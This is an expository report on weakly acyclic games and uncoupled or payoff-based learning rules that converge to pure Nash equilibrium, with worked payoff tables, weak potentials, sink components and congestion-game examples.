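# Weakly acyclic games and the convergence of uncoupled learning to pure Nash equilibrium

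## Games, learning rules and what convergence means

A game is weakly acyclic if, from any starting point, players can reach a stable outcome through some sequence of moves in which one player moves at a time and each move benefits the player who makes it. An outcome is stable if no player can gain by moving alone. Other sequences of such moves may cycle. The property interests economists and control engineers because it lets players who know only their own payoffs, or only the payoffs they happen to have received, find a stable outcome by following simple random rules.

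*Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2023) credits the economist H. Peyton Young with bringing the concept into the study of how play changes over time. *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) examines how people with little information and limited rationality can come to share a convention. In its model, a few players are drawn at random from a large population each period, and each chooses the best action against a sample of what others did in the past. For a large class of games, play settles with probability 1 on one stable pattern, which becomes the customary way to play. *The Economics of Convention* (Young, 1996) defines a convention as behaviour that is "customary, expected and self-enforcing". The rules of the road are a standard example.

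### A game and its equilibria

Two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each can keep left or right. If they choose the same side, they pass safely and each get a payoff of 1. Otherwise they block each other and each get 0. In each cell below, the first number is driver 1's payoff and the second is driver 2's.

| | Driver 2: Left | Driver 2: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1: Left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
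| Driver 1: Right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a finite game, meaning that it has finitely many players and each player has finitely many actions. An action profile consists of one action for each player. The driving game has four action profiles, while a game with ten players and three actions each has 59,049. Each player also has a payoff function, which assigns a number to every action profile. In symbols, player $i$ chooses an action $a_i$, the profile is $a=(a_1,\dots,a_n)$, the actions of everyone except $i$ are $a_{-i}$, and player $i$ receives $U_i(a)$.

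A better reply is a change of one player's action that strictly raises that player's payoff while the other players' actions stay fixed. From the profile (Left, Right), driver 1's better reply is to switch to Right, and driver 2's is to switch to Left. A best reply is an action that gives a player the highest possible payoff against the others' current actions. If a player has two actions, every better reply leads to a best reply, but a player with three or more may improve without reaching a best reply.

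A pure Nash equilibrium, or pure equilibrium for short, is a profile from which no player has a better reply:

$$U_i(a_i,a_{-i}) \ge U_i(a_i',a_{-i}) \quad\text{for every player } i \text{ and every action } a_i'.$$

The driving game has two pure Nash equilibria, (Left, Left) and (Right, Right). Both are strict, meaning each driver would lose by switching alone. Suppose instead that driver 2 also got 1 at (Left, Right). Then (Left, Left) would still be an equilibrium, since driver 2 gains nothing by switching, but it would no longer be strict, and if driver 2 breaks ties at random, they might switch to Right. This is why many theorems assume a game without payoff ties.

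These definitions depend only on how each player ranks their payoffs, so multiplying driver 1's payoffs by a thousand doesn't change the better replies or the pure equilibria. The driving game also has a mixed equilibrium in which each driver tosses a fair coin, because either side of the road gives an expected payoff of 1/2 against a driver who does so. Every finite game has a mixed equilibrium, while some have no pure one. However, better replies made one move at a time can lead to a pure equilibrium, but not to a mixed one.

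### What a player may use

In repeated simultaneous play, the players face the same game in periods 0, 1, 2 and so on. In each period, they all choose actions at the same time and then receive their payoffs. A learning rule maps what a player has seen so far to probabilities for that player's next action.

When players choose simultaneously, best replies can fail to converge even in the driving game. If each driver always plays the best reply to the other's last choice and they start at (Left, Right), both switch, which brings them to (Right, Left). Both then switch back, and the cycle repeats forever, with the drivers blocking each other in every period.

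How hard it is to do better depends on what the players know. If they all know everyone's payoffs, they can check the profiles in an agreed order and play the first equilibrium they find. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, rule this out with a condition they call uncoupledness. A learning rule is uncoupled if a player's behaviour does not depend on the other players' payoff functions. The player may still know their own payoff function and observe everyone's actions. Hart and Mas-Colell justify the condition by arguing that other people's actions are much easier to observe than the reasons for them.

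An uncoupled rule must give a player the same action probabilities in any two games where that player has the same payoff function and has seen the same history of play, however much the other players' payoffs differ.

Sometimes even this is too much to assume. Young (2008), in *Learning by Trial and Error*, gives the example of commuters choosing routes to work. Each commuter's time on the road depends on the routes of all the others, but no commuter can know those routes, or how they affect the journey. A payoff-based rule uses only the player's own past actions and the payoffs that followed. In the notation of Marden, Young and colleagues (2009), in *Payoff-Based Dynamics for Multiplayer Weakly Acyclic Games*, leaving out measurement noise, the probabilities $p_i(t)$ that player $i$ uses in period $t$ have the form

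$$p_i(t)=F_i\big(a(0),\dots,a(t-1);\,U_i\big)$$

for an uncoupled player who sees everything, and

$$p_i(t)=F_i\big(\{a_i(0),U_i(a(0))\},\dots,\{a_i(t-1),U_i(a(t-1))\}\big)$$

for a payoff-based one. The change looks small, but it takes away the ability to reason about actions not taken. An uncoupled commuter can work out what the other route would have cost yesterday. A payoff-based commuter has to drive it, on a day when the traffic may be different.

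Payoff-based rules are also called "completely uncoupled" or "radically uncoupled". Talebi (2013), in *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays*, compares the player to someone operating a black box, who puts in an action and gets out a payoff. The player need not know how many other players there are. The definition is still in use, and *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (2026) describes the class as well known and highly restrictive.

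A learning rule has recall $R$ if a player's choice depends only on the last $R$ periods of play. It is stationary if the same recent history always leads to the same choice probabilities, regardless of the date. In *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games*, Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026) call rules "simple adaptive" if they are uncoupled and stationary with recall 1. No rule of this kind converges to a pure Nash equilibrium in every game that has one.

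Requiring stationarity closes a loophole in uncoupledness. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, point out that players who can count periods could use their actions in the first stretch of the game to encode their payoff functions. The rule would still be formally uncoupled, but every player would know all the payoff functions by the end of that stretch.

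### Why nobody can recognise an equilibrium alone

Players who can move at random could try profiles until they reach an equilibrium, but they would have difficulty knowing when to stop because, as Hart and Mas-Colell write in the 2006 paper, "no player can, alone, recognize a Nash equilibrium".

At (Left, Left), driver 1 knows that Left is a best reply to Left, but not whether driver 2 also wants to match. If driver 2 does, the profile is an equilibrium. If driver 2 wants to be on the opposite side instead, driver 2 is about to move and the game has no pure equilibrium.

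Each player can check whether their own action is a best reply, and a profile is an equilibrium exactly when every player's action is one. Players can therefore share the work of recognising an equilibrium if each keeps their action when it is a best reply and changes it otherwise. But a player who is keeping their action learns that someone else is not playing a best reply only when that person moves, and after the move the first player's own action may no longer be a best reply.

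Payoff-based players cannot do even their own part of the equilibrium check by reasoning. They have to try other actions to find out whether one is better, preferably while the other players keep their actions fixed. Hart and Mas-Colell concluded that such players would have to keep experimenting even at what looks like an equilibrium. This continued experimentation affects what kind of convergence can be proved.

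### Markov chains

Most of the proofs treat play as a finite Markov chain, a process that moves at random among finitely many states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. When players use stationary rules with recall $R$, the state is the last $R$ profiles. The driving game has 4 states at recall 1 and 16 at recall 2. Payoff-based players often remember something else, such as a usual action and the payoff they expect from it, but the same method works as long as the number of possible memories is finite.

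An absorbing state is one that the process never leaves. A recurrent class is a set of states that the process cannot leave once inside, and within which it can get from any state to any other. An absorbing state is therefore a recurrent class with one member. States outside every recurrent class are transient. The process may pass through them, but with probability 1 it eventually enters a recurrent class and stays there.

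The two drivers who always switch to the best reply give an example of each kind. (Left, Left) and (Right, Right) are both absorbing. The two blocked profiles form a separate recurrent class, because each leads only to the other.

Hart and Mas-Colell use a slightly different rule for two-player games. A player who made a best reply last period repeats the action, and any other player picks an action at random, each with equal probability. At a blocked profile both drivers pick at random, so with probability 1/2 they match in the next period, and then they stay matched. The blocked profiles are therefore transient under this rule. The chance that the drivers are still blocked after ten periods is $1/2^{10}$, or about one in a thousand, and on average they take two periods to match.

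The same reasoning works for any finite chain in which every state has some route to an absorbing state. Because there are finitely many states, there is a number of steps $m$ and a probability $q>0$ such that, from any state, the process reaches an absorbing state within $m$ steps with probability at least $q$. The probability that it has not reached one after $km$ steps is then at most $(1-q)^k$, which goes to 0 as $k$ grows. The argument requires only that a route exists, however unlikely the players are to take it on any one attempt. It does not guarantee fast convergence, because $q$ can be extremely small.

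### Three claims that sound alike

Papers in this field announce that play "converges to", "reaches" or "leads to" equilibrium, and they do not all mean the same thing.

The strongest of the usual claims is almost-sure convergence of play, which means that, with probability 1, there is some period after which the players repeat the same pure equilibrium forever. That period is random, and the players get no signal that it has arrived. When the states are profiles, play converges in this sense exactly when every recurrent class is a single pure equilibrium. This holds for the coin-tossing drivers but not for the drivers who always switch.

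A weaker claim is that, for any probability $p$ below 1, the rule can be adjusted so that play is at a pure equilibrium with probability at least $p$ in every late enough period. Marden and colleagues prove their theorems in this form. They adjust the rule by making the experimentation rate ε, the probability that a player tries a random action in a given period, small enough. Play keeps leaving equilibrium and coming back, so it never settles.

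The remaining claim is about the share of periods in which play is at equilibrium. Young (2008) formally defines a property as holding "at least $r$ of the time" if, in almost every run of the process, the long-run proportion of periods with that property is at least $r$.

Settling for ever implies both of the weaker claims. Those two are easy to confuse, but neither implies the other. Suppose the always-switching drivers start at a profile chosen at random. The probability of equilibrium is exactly 1/2 in every period, but the share of time spent at equilibrium is 1 in half of the runs and 0 in the other half, so no single run spends half its time there. Now suppose two drivers keep left, except that driver 2 crosses over in every hundredth period. They are at equilibrium 99% of the time, yet the probability of equilibrium is zero in every hundredth period, however late.

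In practice the two weaker claims often give the same number, because the late-period probabilities of an aperiodic finite chain with one recurrent class approach its long-run shares. Suppose the coin-tossing drivers also experiment, each picking a random side with probability ε regardless of past play. Every profile can now follow every other, so no profile is absorbing. The long-run share of periods at equilibrium is $1/(1+2\varepsilon-\varepsilon^2)$. With ε = 0.01 this is about 98%, which is also very nearly the probability that the drivers are at equilibrium on any particular late date.

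Lecture slides from Brookings (2016) restate the theorem of Marden and colleagues as equilibrium play "at least 1 – ε of the time", where ε is also the experimentation rate. Taken literally, this is slightly too strong. If three players have two actions each and every equilibrium is strict, their experiments alone move play away from equilibrium in about 1.5ε of periods, which is more than ε. It is safer to choose the desired share of time in equilibrium first, and then an experimentation rate small enough to achieve it.

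Other results concern how often each player uses each action over the long run, and these can be much weaker than they sound. The always-switching drivers who started at (Left, Right) each spend half their time on the left, which matches the coin-tossing mixed equilibrium, but they never get past each other. Talebi warns that such results do not imply that actual play is close to equilibrium at any given time.

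Whether a convergence theorem is true can depend on the kind of convergence it claims. Young (2008) proved that a payoff-based rule can keep play at a pure equilibrium for as large a share of the time as desired, short of all of it, in almost every game that has such an equilibrium. Babichenko (2012), in *Completely uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibria*, proved that no payoff-based rule makes play settle forever in almost all of those games. An earlier version with the same title, Babichenko (2010), showed that payoff-based rules with finite memory can achieve any chosen share below 100%, but none can make the share tend to 100% across almost all such games.

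## The weakly acyclic property

Suppose players change their actions one at a time, and only when the change raises their own payoff. Whether they can reach a pure equilibrium depends on which action profiles lead to which, and a directed graph records this. Its nodes are the action profiles, and an arc runs from profile $a$ to profile $b$ if one player can turn $a$ into $b$ by a better reply. In the driving game, this better-reply graph has four nodes and four arcs. Two arcs leave each blocked profile, one to (Left, Left) and one to (Right, Right), depending on which driver switches.

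The best-reply graph keeps only the arcs of the better-reply graph that lead to a best reply. It can have fewer arcs than the better-reply graph if some player has three or more actions. But a player who has a better reply always has one that is a best reply, so in both graphs the profiles without outgoing arcs are the pure equilibria.

### Every path or some path

A game is acyclic if its better-reply graph has no cycles. A better-reply path then never visits a profile twice, so with finitely many profiles it must end, and it can end only at a pure equilibrium. The standard example is an exact potential game, in which the change in a single function of the profile equals the deviating player's gain. A game is weakly acyclic if every profile has at least one better-reply path to a pure equilibrium.

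Fabrikant, Jaggard and Schapira (2011), in *On the Structure of Weakly Acyclic Games*, illustrate the difference with a game inspired by Internet routing. Three networks send traffic to the same destination, and each can deliver its traffic directly or hand it to a neighbour. Network 1 can hand its traffic to network 3, network 2 to network 1, and network 3 to network 2. Each could also use its other neighbour, but those routes all have the lowest possible payoff. A network does best if its neighbour passes the traffic on to the third network, which delivers it. Delivering directly is second best, and handing the traffic to a neighbour that delivers it directly is third. If all three networks hand over their traffic, it circles and never arrives.

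The only pure equilibrium is for all three to deliver directly. To see how play can miss it, write each profile as the set of networks that hand over. The following moves are all best replies:

$$\{2,3\}\to\{3\}\to\{1,3\}\to\{1\}\to\{1,2\}\to\{2\}\to\{2,3\}.$$

Fabrikant and colleagues note that a temporary failure of the link between network 2 and the destination could start this cycle. But at $\{3\}$, $\{1\}$ and $\{2\}$, the one network that hands over would also gain by delivering directly. If it moves before the others, play reaches the equilibrium and stops. The game is therefore weakly acyclic but not acyclic, and whether play ends depends on when each network moves.

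In other games it depends on how well the players choose. Apt and Simon (2012), in *A Classification of Weakly Acyclic Games*, give this one, in which player 1 picks the row and receives the first number in each cell:

| | Column L | Column C | Column R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row T | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 2 |
| Row B | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

The better-reply graph contains the cycle (T,L) → (T,C) → (B,C) → (B,L) → (T,L). Its first step is not a best reply, because the column player gets 1 by moving to C but would get 2 by moving to R, which leads to the equilibrium (T,R). If both players always choose best replies, every path ends at (T,R), so the best-reply graph is acyclic.

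Milchtaich (2026), in *Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games*, puts the four possible properties in order of strength:

acyclic ⇒ best-reply acyclic ⇒ best-reply weakly acyclic ⇒ weakly acyclic.

The first implication holds because deleting arcs cannot create a cycle. The second holds because every path in a finite graph without cycles ends, so at least one path from each profile does. The third holds because a path of best-reply improvements is also a better-reply path. None of the converses holds. Apt and Simon's game is best-reply acyclic but not acyclic, and the routing game is best-reply weakly acyclic but not best-reply acyclic. The third converse fails in the 3×3 game further below, where from some profile no best-reply path reaches a pure Nash equilibrium but a better-reply path does.

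### Weak potentials

A weak potential is a function $P$ that assigns a number to each profile so that, at every profile that is not a pure equilibrium, at least one better reply raises $P$. Other better replies may lower it. If every better reply raises $P$, then $P$ is a potential in the ordinary sense.

Milchtaich also uses the idea of a priority rule. Such a rule forbids some better replies but leaves at least one at every profile that is not an equilibrium. It might say that player 1 moves before player 2 whenever both can gain, for example. In these terms, the following statements about a finite game are equivalent:

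1. Some priority rule leaves a graph without cycles.
2. The game has a weak potential.
3. From every profile, some better-reply path leads to a pure equilibrium.

Milchtaich takes the first statement as the definition of weak acyclicity and credits the theorem to earlier work by Monderer and Shapley and by Kukushkin. The proof is a cycle of implications among the three statements.

Suppose statement 3 holds. Let $d(a)$ be the distance from profile $a$ to the nearest pure equilibrium, meaning the number of moves in the shortest better-reply path that gets there, and let

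$$P(a)=-d(a).$$

If $a$ is not an equilibrium, then $d(a)$ is at least 1, and the first move on a shortest path leads to a profile whose distance is $d(a)-1$. That move raises $P$ by 1, so $P$ is a weak potential and statement 2 holds.

Now suppose the game has a weak potential $P$, and we forbid every better reply that does not raise $P$. By definition, each profile that is not an equilibrium still has at least one outgoing arc. The remaining arcs cannot form a cycle, because $P$ rises along every arc and a cycle would return it to its starting value. This gives statement 1.

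Finally, suppose some priority rule leaves no cycles. Start at any profile and keep making moves that the rule allows. No profile can come up twice, so play stops after finitely many moves, and it can stop only where the rule allows no move, which is at a pure equilibrium. This is statement 3. $\square$

The same proof works for the best-reply graph if "best reply" replaces "better reply" throughout. Similarly, in an acyclic game, minus the length of the *longest* path from a profile is an ordinary potential.

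A weak potential is a tool for the analyst, but the players need not know it and have no reason to increase its value. A better reply can reduce the distance to equilibrium by at most 1, since otherwise a shorter path would already have existed, but it can increase the distance by much more. Apt and Simon make a similar point about the definition of weak acyclicity, which guarantees that an equilibrium can be found but does not help the players find it.

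The distances also provide a test for weak acyclicity. Each pure equilibrium gets the number 0. Every other profile with an arc to a 0 gets 1, every remaining profile with an arc to a 1 gets 2, and so on. The game is weakly acyclic exactly when every profile receives a number. With ten players and three actions each, a computer can easily check all 59,049 profiles and the 20 possible single-player changes at each. However, each added player multiplies the number of profiles, and large games usually come as a compact description, such as a road network, instead of a full payoff table. Fabrikant and colleagues cite a proof by Mirrokni and Skopalik that the test is PSPACE-complete for games in compact form, so it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. They add that one cannot even hope for short, easily checked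 proofs that a game is weakly acyclic, except in special cases.

### Sink components

A game can have a pure equilibrium and still fail to be weakly acyclic. Yongacoglu, Hickey and colleagues (2024), in *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning*, give this example:

| | Column L | Column C | Column R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row T | 9, 9 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Row M | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
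| Row B | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

The only pure equilibrium is (T,L), where both players get 9. At (M,C) the column player gains by moving to R. The row player then gains by moving to B, then the column player by returning to C, and then the row player by returning to M. Neither player gains by leaving these four profiles, because T pays the row player 0 against C or R, and L pays the column player 0 against M or B. Both players would be far better off at (T,L), but whoever moved towards it first would lose by doing so.

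The four profiles form a sink component, which is a set of profiles where better replies lead from any member to any other and never out of the set. A single pure equilibrium is the smallest kind. Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta (2005) introduced these sets as "sink equilibria" in *Sink Equilibria and Convergence*, working mainly with the best-reply graph. They wanted to describe where selfish play ends up, including in games without a pure equilibrium. Sink components make this possible because every finite game has at least one.

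A path leads from every profile to a sink component. Among the profiles that better replies can reach from a profile $a$, choose a profile $b$ from which play can reach the fewest profiles. Let $c$ be any profile reachable from $b$. Every profile reachable from $c$ is also reachable from $b$. Since $b$ has the fewest reachable profiles, play must be able to reach the same profiles from $c$ as from $b$, including $b$ itself. So play can always return to $b$, and the profiles reachable from $b$ form a sink component.

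It follows, as Fabrikant and colleagues state, that a game is weakly acyclic if and only if every sink component is a single pure equilibrium. If every sink component is a single equilibrium, the path from each profile to a sink component ends at an equilibrium. If some sink component has several members, none of them is an equilibrium, since each has a better reply leading to another member. No better-reply path that starts in the component reaches an equilibrium, so the game is not weakly acyclic.

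Sink components are also the recurrent classes of a Markov chain in which, at each step, one randomly chosen player makes a random better reply. The chain settles at a pure equilibrium with probability 1 from every starting point exactly when the game is weakly acyclic. *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (2025) examines how closely these components match the long-run behaviour of the replicator, a standard continuous-time model of learning.

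### A game in which best replies miss the equilibrium

Marden and colleagues illustrate weak acyclicity with a game that looks much like the last one:

| | Column L | Column C | Column R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row U | 0, 0 | 0.1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Row M | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row D | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

The only pure equilibrium is (U,R). Best replies again go round four profiles:

$$(M,L)\to(M,C)\to(D,C)\to(D,L)\to(M,L).$$

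At each of these profiles, one player has a payoff of 1 and stays put, while the other has 0 and moves. At three of the four profiles, the moving player has only one better reply, which continues the cycle. At (M,C), the row player has two. Moving to D raises the row player's payoff from 0 to 1 and continues the cycle. Moving to U raises it to only 0.1, but at (U,C) the column player can gain by moving to R, which reaches the equilibrium.

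This is the only way out of the cycle. Even after the row player moves to U, the column player must move next, because the row player would gain by moving to D, which would return play to the cycle.

The distances to (U,R) are as follows:

| | Column L | Column C | Column R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row U | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Row M | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Row D | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Every profile has a finite distance to equilibrium, so the game is weakly acyclic, and the negatives of these distances form a weak potential. The largest distance is five, at (D,C). From there, play must pass through (D,L) and (M,L) to return to (M,C), where it can leave the cycle. The row player's best reply at (M,C) moves play to (D,C) and raises the distance from two to five, while the inferior reply lowers it to one.

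The full graph has 13 arcs, and the move from (M,C) to (U,C) is the only one that does not lead to a best reply. Without it, the four profiles of the cycle form a sink component of the best-reply graph, so the game is not best-reply weakly acyclic. Players who move only to best replies never leave the cycle if they start on it. If they start at (U,L), (U,C), (M,R) or (D,R), the outcome depends on who moves first. For example, from (M,R) the row player moves to U and reaches the equilibrium, but the column player moves to C and enters the cycle.

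In the routing game, an outsider could have ended the cycle by choosing which network moved next. Choosing who moves would not help here, since only one player can gain at each profile of the cycle. A priority rule that restricts the choice of action does help. If the rule forbids the row player from moving to D, the best reply to C, the remaining graph has no cycles and every path ends at (U,R).

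The game's classification depends on the row player's payoff of 0.1 at (U,C), even though the row player does not receive this payoff at the equilibrium or on the cycle. For any value strictly between 0 and 1, the game is weakly acyclic but not best-reply weakly acyclic. At 0 or below, moving to U at (M,C) is no longer an improvement, so the cycle has no exit and the game is not weakly acyclic. At 1 or above, U is a best reply to C, and the game is best-reply weakly acyclic.

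Other examples of this gap have the same structure. In one from Fabrikant and colleagues, the players go round a cycle in which one gets 2 and the other gets 0 at each profile, while both get 3 at the equilibrium. The way out of the cycle is again a better reply that is not a best reply. It gives the row player 1, while the best reply gives 2. Two-player examples must have at least three actions for each player, because Fabrikant and colleagues prove that if one player has only two actions, a pure equilibrium is enough to make the game best-reply weakly acyclic.

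### How definitions differ between authors

Whether the 3×3 game is weakly acyclic depends on the definition. Marden and colleagues, Apt and Simon, and Fabrikant and colleagues allow any better reply on the path to equilibrium, and this report does the same. Milchtaich notes that Young's original definition in *The Evolution of Conventions* uses best replies, and the 3×3 game does not meet that definition. Fabrikant and colleagues report that some economists call the better-reply version the "weak finite-improvement path property", and that Yamamori and Takahashi call the best-reply version "quasi-acyclicity".

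Payoff ties cause a second difference. As Milchtaich points out, the graph in Young's definition includes moves between two equally good best replies, so its only dead ends are strict equilibria. Another of Apt and Simon's games shows how much this matters:

| | Column L | Column C | Column R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row T | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row B | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

Best replies can cycle through (T,L), (B,L), (B,C) and (T,C). At (T,C), L and R are both best replies for the column player, and choosing R leads to the pure equilibrium (T,R). If players move only when they gain, the game is therefore best-reply weakly acyclic. But (T,R) is not strict, so if players may also switch between tied best replies, the column player can switch from R back to L and restart the cycle. The graph then has no dead end, and all six profiles form one sink component.

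Avramopoulos (2018), in *On incremental deployability*, goes further and defines a "drifting" version of sink equilibria, in which players may make any move that does not hurt them. This rule gives the 3×3 game of Marden and colleagues extra exits. At (D,L), for example, the row player gets 0 from either D or U, so play can drift to (U,L) and from there reach the equilibrium (U,R). Similar ties open exits at (M,L) and (D,C), and no profile is then more than two moves from (U,R). Drifting can also take players away from a non-strict equilibrium, so allowing it may make a game easier or harder to settle.

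Yongacoglu and colleagues avoid the second effect. They count a reply as "better" if its payoff is at least that of the current action, but a player who is already playing a best reply must not switch. They also let several players switch actions at once. Every better-reply path in the usual sense is still a path under their definition, so their class of weakly acyclic games contains the usual one. It also contains games that are weakly acyclic only because of ties or simultaneous moves.

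The main lesson of the 3×3 game holds however one treats ties. Lowering the row player's payoff at (U,L) and the column player's payoffs at (M,R) and (D,R) from 0 to −0.01 closes the three exits that relied on ties and leaves all nine distances unchanged. Breaking the two remaining ties in either direction does not change the distances either. In the resulting generic game, the cycle still has a single exit, through a better reply that is not a best reply. A theorem about weakly acyclic games therefore covers this game if it uses the wider definition, but not if it uses Young's.

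## Kinds of games that are weakly acyclic

When a game is too large to check profile by profile, proving that it is weakly acyclic requires using the structure of its payoffs, often through a weak potential. In the simplest cases, every better reply raises this potential.

### Common interests and congestion

At each profile of an identical-interest game, all players get the same payoff, as the two drivers do. Every better reply raises this common payoff, so play cannot cycle. The profile with the highest common payoff is an equilibrium, but play may stop at a worse one. If the drivers each got 2 when both kept left and 1 when both kept right, (Right, Right) would still be an equilibrium.

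In an exact potential game, the players' payoffs may differ, as long as some function $P$ satisfies

$$P(a_i',a_{-i})-P(a_i,a_{-i})=U_i(a_i',a_{-i})-U_i(a_i,a_{-i})$$

for every player and every change of action, so these games are acyclic too.

Congestion games are the best-known example. Robert Rosenthal introduced them in 1973. In the simplest version, each player picks one road, and a player on road $k$ gets $S_k(m)$ if $m$ players use it. Let $n_k$ be the number of players on road $k$. The potential is

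$$P(a)=\sum_k\sum_{m=1}^{n_k}S_k(m).$$

For each road, the inner sum adds what a driver would get there alone, with one other driver, and so on up to the present number of drivers. When a player moves from road $j$ to road $k$, the sum for $j$ loses its last term, $S_j(n_j)$, which is the player's old payoff, and the sum for $k$ gains the term $S_k(n_k+1)$, which is the player's new payoff. The total over all roads therefore changes by the player's gain.

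Suppose road A takes 10 minutes for each driver on it, road B always takes 25 minutes, and three drivers all use A. Each spends 30 minutes, and the potential is $-(10+20+30)=-60$. If one driver moves to B, that driver saves 5 minutes, and the potential rises by 5 to $-(10+20+25)=-55$. Total driving time falls by 25 minutes, from 90 to 65, because the other two drivers each save 10 minutes, but the change in the potential reflects only the mover's gain.

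In Rosenthal's full model, each player chooses a combination of roads, such as a route across a city, and receives the sum of the payoffs from those roads. The same potential works, because when a player switches routes, the terms for roads on both the old and new routes cancel.

### When players differ about congestion

Rosenthal's potential depends on everyone on a road getting the same payoff from it. Milchtaich (1996), in *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions*, drops this assumption. Player $i$ gets $S_{ij}(n_j)$ at site $j$, where $n_j$ is the number of players there, and the function may differ between players. Milchtaich assumes instead that each player picks only one site and that a player's payoff there never rises when more players choose it. One application is to animals choosing where to feed. In an experiment the paper describes, six sticklebacks were fed from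 two ends of a tank and, on average, divided themselves in proportion to the food supply. Fish may also differ in which food they like and how much they fear predators.

With two sites, these games are still acyclic. In a cycle, some player's move from site 1 to site 2 would leave site 2 at its most crowded and site 1 at its emptiest. That player prefers site 2 even then, so they would never move back and the cycle could not close.

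With three sites and three players, best replies can cycle. In Milchtaich's example, each player has a favourite site, a second choice and a site the player always avoids. Player 1's favourite is site 3 and second choice is site 2. Player 2's are sites 1 and 3, and player 3's are sites 2 and 1. With all payoffs multiplied by 6, a player gets 4 for being alone at the favourite site, 2 for being alone at the second choice, −1 for sharing the second choice with one other player and −2 for sharing the favourite with one other. The table shows the cycle, and each profile lists the sites of players 1, 2 and 3 in that order.

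| Profile | Payoffs | Move that continues the cycle | Move that ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2,1,1) | 2, −2, −1 | Player 1 to site 3 | Player 2 to site 3 |
| (3,1,1) | 4, −2, −1 | Player 2 to site 3 | Player 3 to site 2 |
| (3,3,1) | −2, −1, 2 | Player 3 to site 2 | Player 1 to site 2 |
| (3,3,2) | −2, −1, 4 | Player 1 to site 2 | Player 2 to site 1 |
| (2,3,2) | −1, 2, −2 | Player 2 to site 1 | Player 3 to site 1 |
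| (2,1,2) | −1, 4, −2 | Player 3 to site 1 | Player 1 to site 3 |

Each move in the last column leads directly to one of the two equilibria, either (3,1,2), where everyone gets 4, or (2,3,1), where everyone gets 2. If a fair coin decides which of the two willing players moves, the chance of completing one full round of the cycle is $1/2^6$, or 1 in 64.

Milchtaich proves that every game of this kind is best-reply weakly acyclic. With $n$ players and $r$ sites, from any profile there is a best-reply path that reaches an equilibrium in at most $r\,n(n+1)/2$ moves, which is 18 in the example. The proof adds players one at a time. Suppose the first $n-1$ players have reached an equilibrium among themselves while player $n$ stayed put. Player $n$ now moves to a best reply, which may set off two chains of moves.

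1. The site that player $n$ joins has one player too many. Someone there may want to leave, which makes another site too crowded, and so on. Each mover arrives when the new site is at its most crowded and all the others are at their emptiest. That player never wants to move again during this chain, so it has at most $n$ moves.
2. The site that player $n$ left may still have a vacancy. Someone may move in and leave a vacancy elsewhere. Every mover leaves a fully occupied site for a better one, which becomes fully occupied in turn. Going back would mean accepting a payoff that the player has already improved on, so each player makes at most $r-1$ moves.

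When both chains have ended, no player wants to move. Together they take at most $n+n(r-1)=rn$ moves, and summing this over the players gives the bound.

Ackermann and Röglin (2008), in *On the Convergence Time of the Best Response Dynamics in Player-specific Congestion*, examine where the cycles come from in games where each player chooses between only two sites, and the pair may differ from player to player. They draw each site as a point and each player as a line joining that player's two sites. If the drawing is a tree, payoff functions common to all players can reproduce everyone's preferences, so the game has a potential and play cannot cycle. The simplest drawing that allows a cycle is a ring. Milchtaich's example is a ring of three sites if we leave out, for each player, the site that player avoids.

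The result does not extend to two broader classes of games. In the first, some players add more to the crowding than others, and Milchtaich finds a game with three players, of weights 1, 2 and 3, that has no pure equilibrium. Each player has two usable sites, which we can call left and right. The players form a ring, and each always wants the opposite side to the player before them, which is impossible for all three at once. In the second, players have personal payoffs and choose whole routes, as Rosenthal's players may. Ackermann and Röglin report that these games need not have a pure equilibrium either.

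### Games solvable by removing actions

An action is a never-best reply if it is not a best reply to any combination of the other players' actions. Suppose we delete all never-best replies from a game, then delete any actions that are never-best replies in the smaller game, and repeat until no never-best replies remain. The game is solvable in this way if every remaining profile is a pure equilibrium.

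Apt and Simon show that these games are weakly acyclic. Milchtaich's 2026 paper on weak potentials gives a short proof, which also shows that best replies are enough to reach a pure equilibrium. In the proof, the height of an action is the number of rounds of deletion it survives, and the average height of the actions in a profile is a weak potential.

To see this, take any profile and let $k$ be the lowest height among its actions. If $k=m$, all the actions survive to the end, and the profile is an equilibrium. If $k<m$, some player $i$ is using an action that disappears in round $k+1$. The other players' actions all survive the first $k$ rounds, so they are still in the game at the start of that round. Player $i$'s action is therefore not a best reply to them. Let player $i$ switch to one that is. The new action survives round $k+1$ as well, because the actions to which it is a best reply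 are present throughout. The switch raises the height of player $i$'s action from $k$ to at least $k+1$ and leaves the other heights alone, so the average goes up. $\square$

Play in these games can still cycle. Suppose players 1 and 2 each choose heads or tails, and player 3 sets a switch. Player 3 always gets 1 for "off" and 0 for "on". While the switch is on, player 1 gets 1 if the coins match, player 2 gets 1 if they differ, and the other gets 0. While it is off, players 1 and 2 each get 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The first round of deletion removes "on" and the second removes tails, leaving only (heads, heads, off). But if the switch starts on and player 3 never gets a turn, players 1 and 2 will keep changing their coins forever.

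Here "on" has height 0, tails has height 1, and both heads and "off" have height 2. At (heads, heads, on), player 2 gains by changing to tails, although this lowers the profile's height from 4/3 to 1. From the same starting profile, player 3's move to "off" raises the height to 2.

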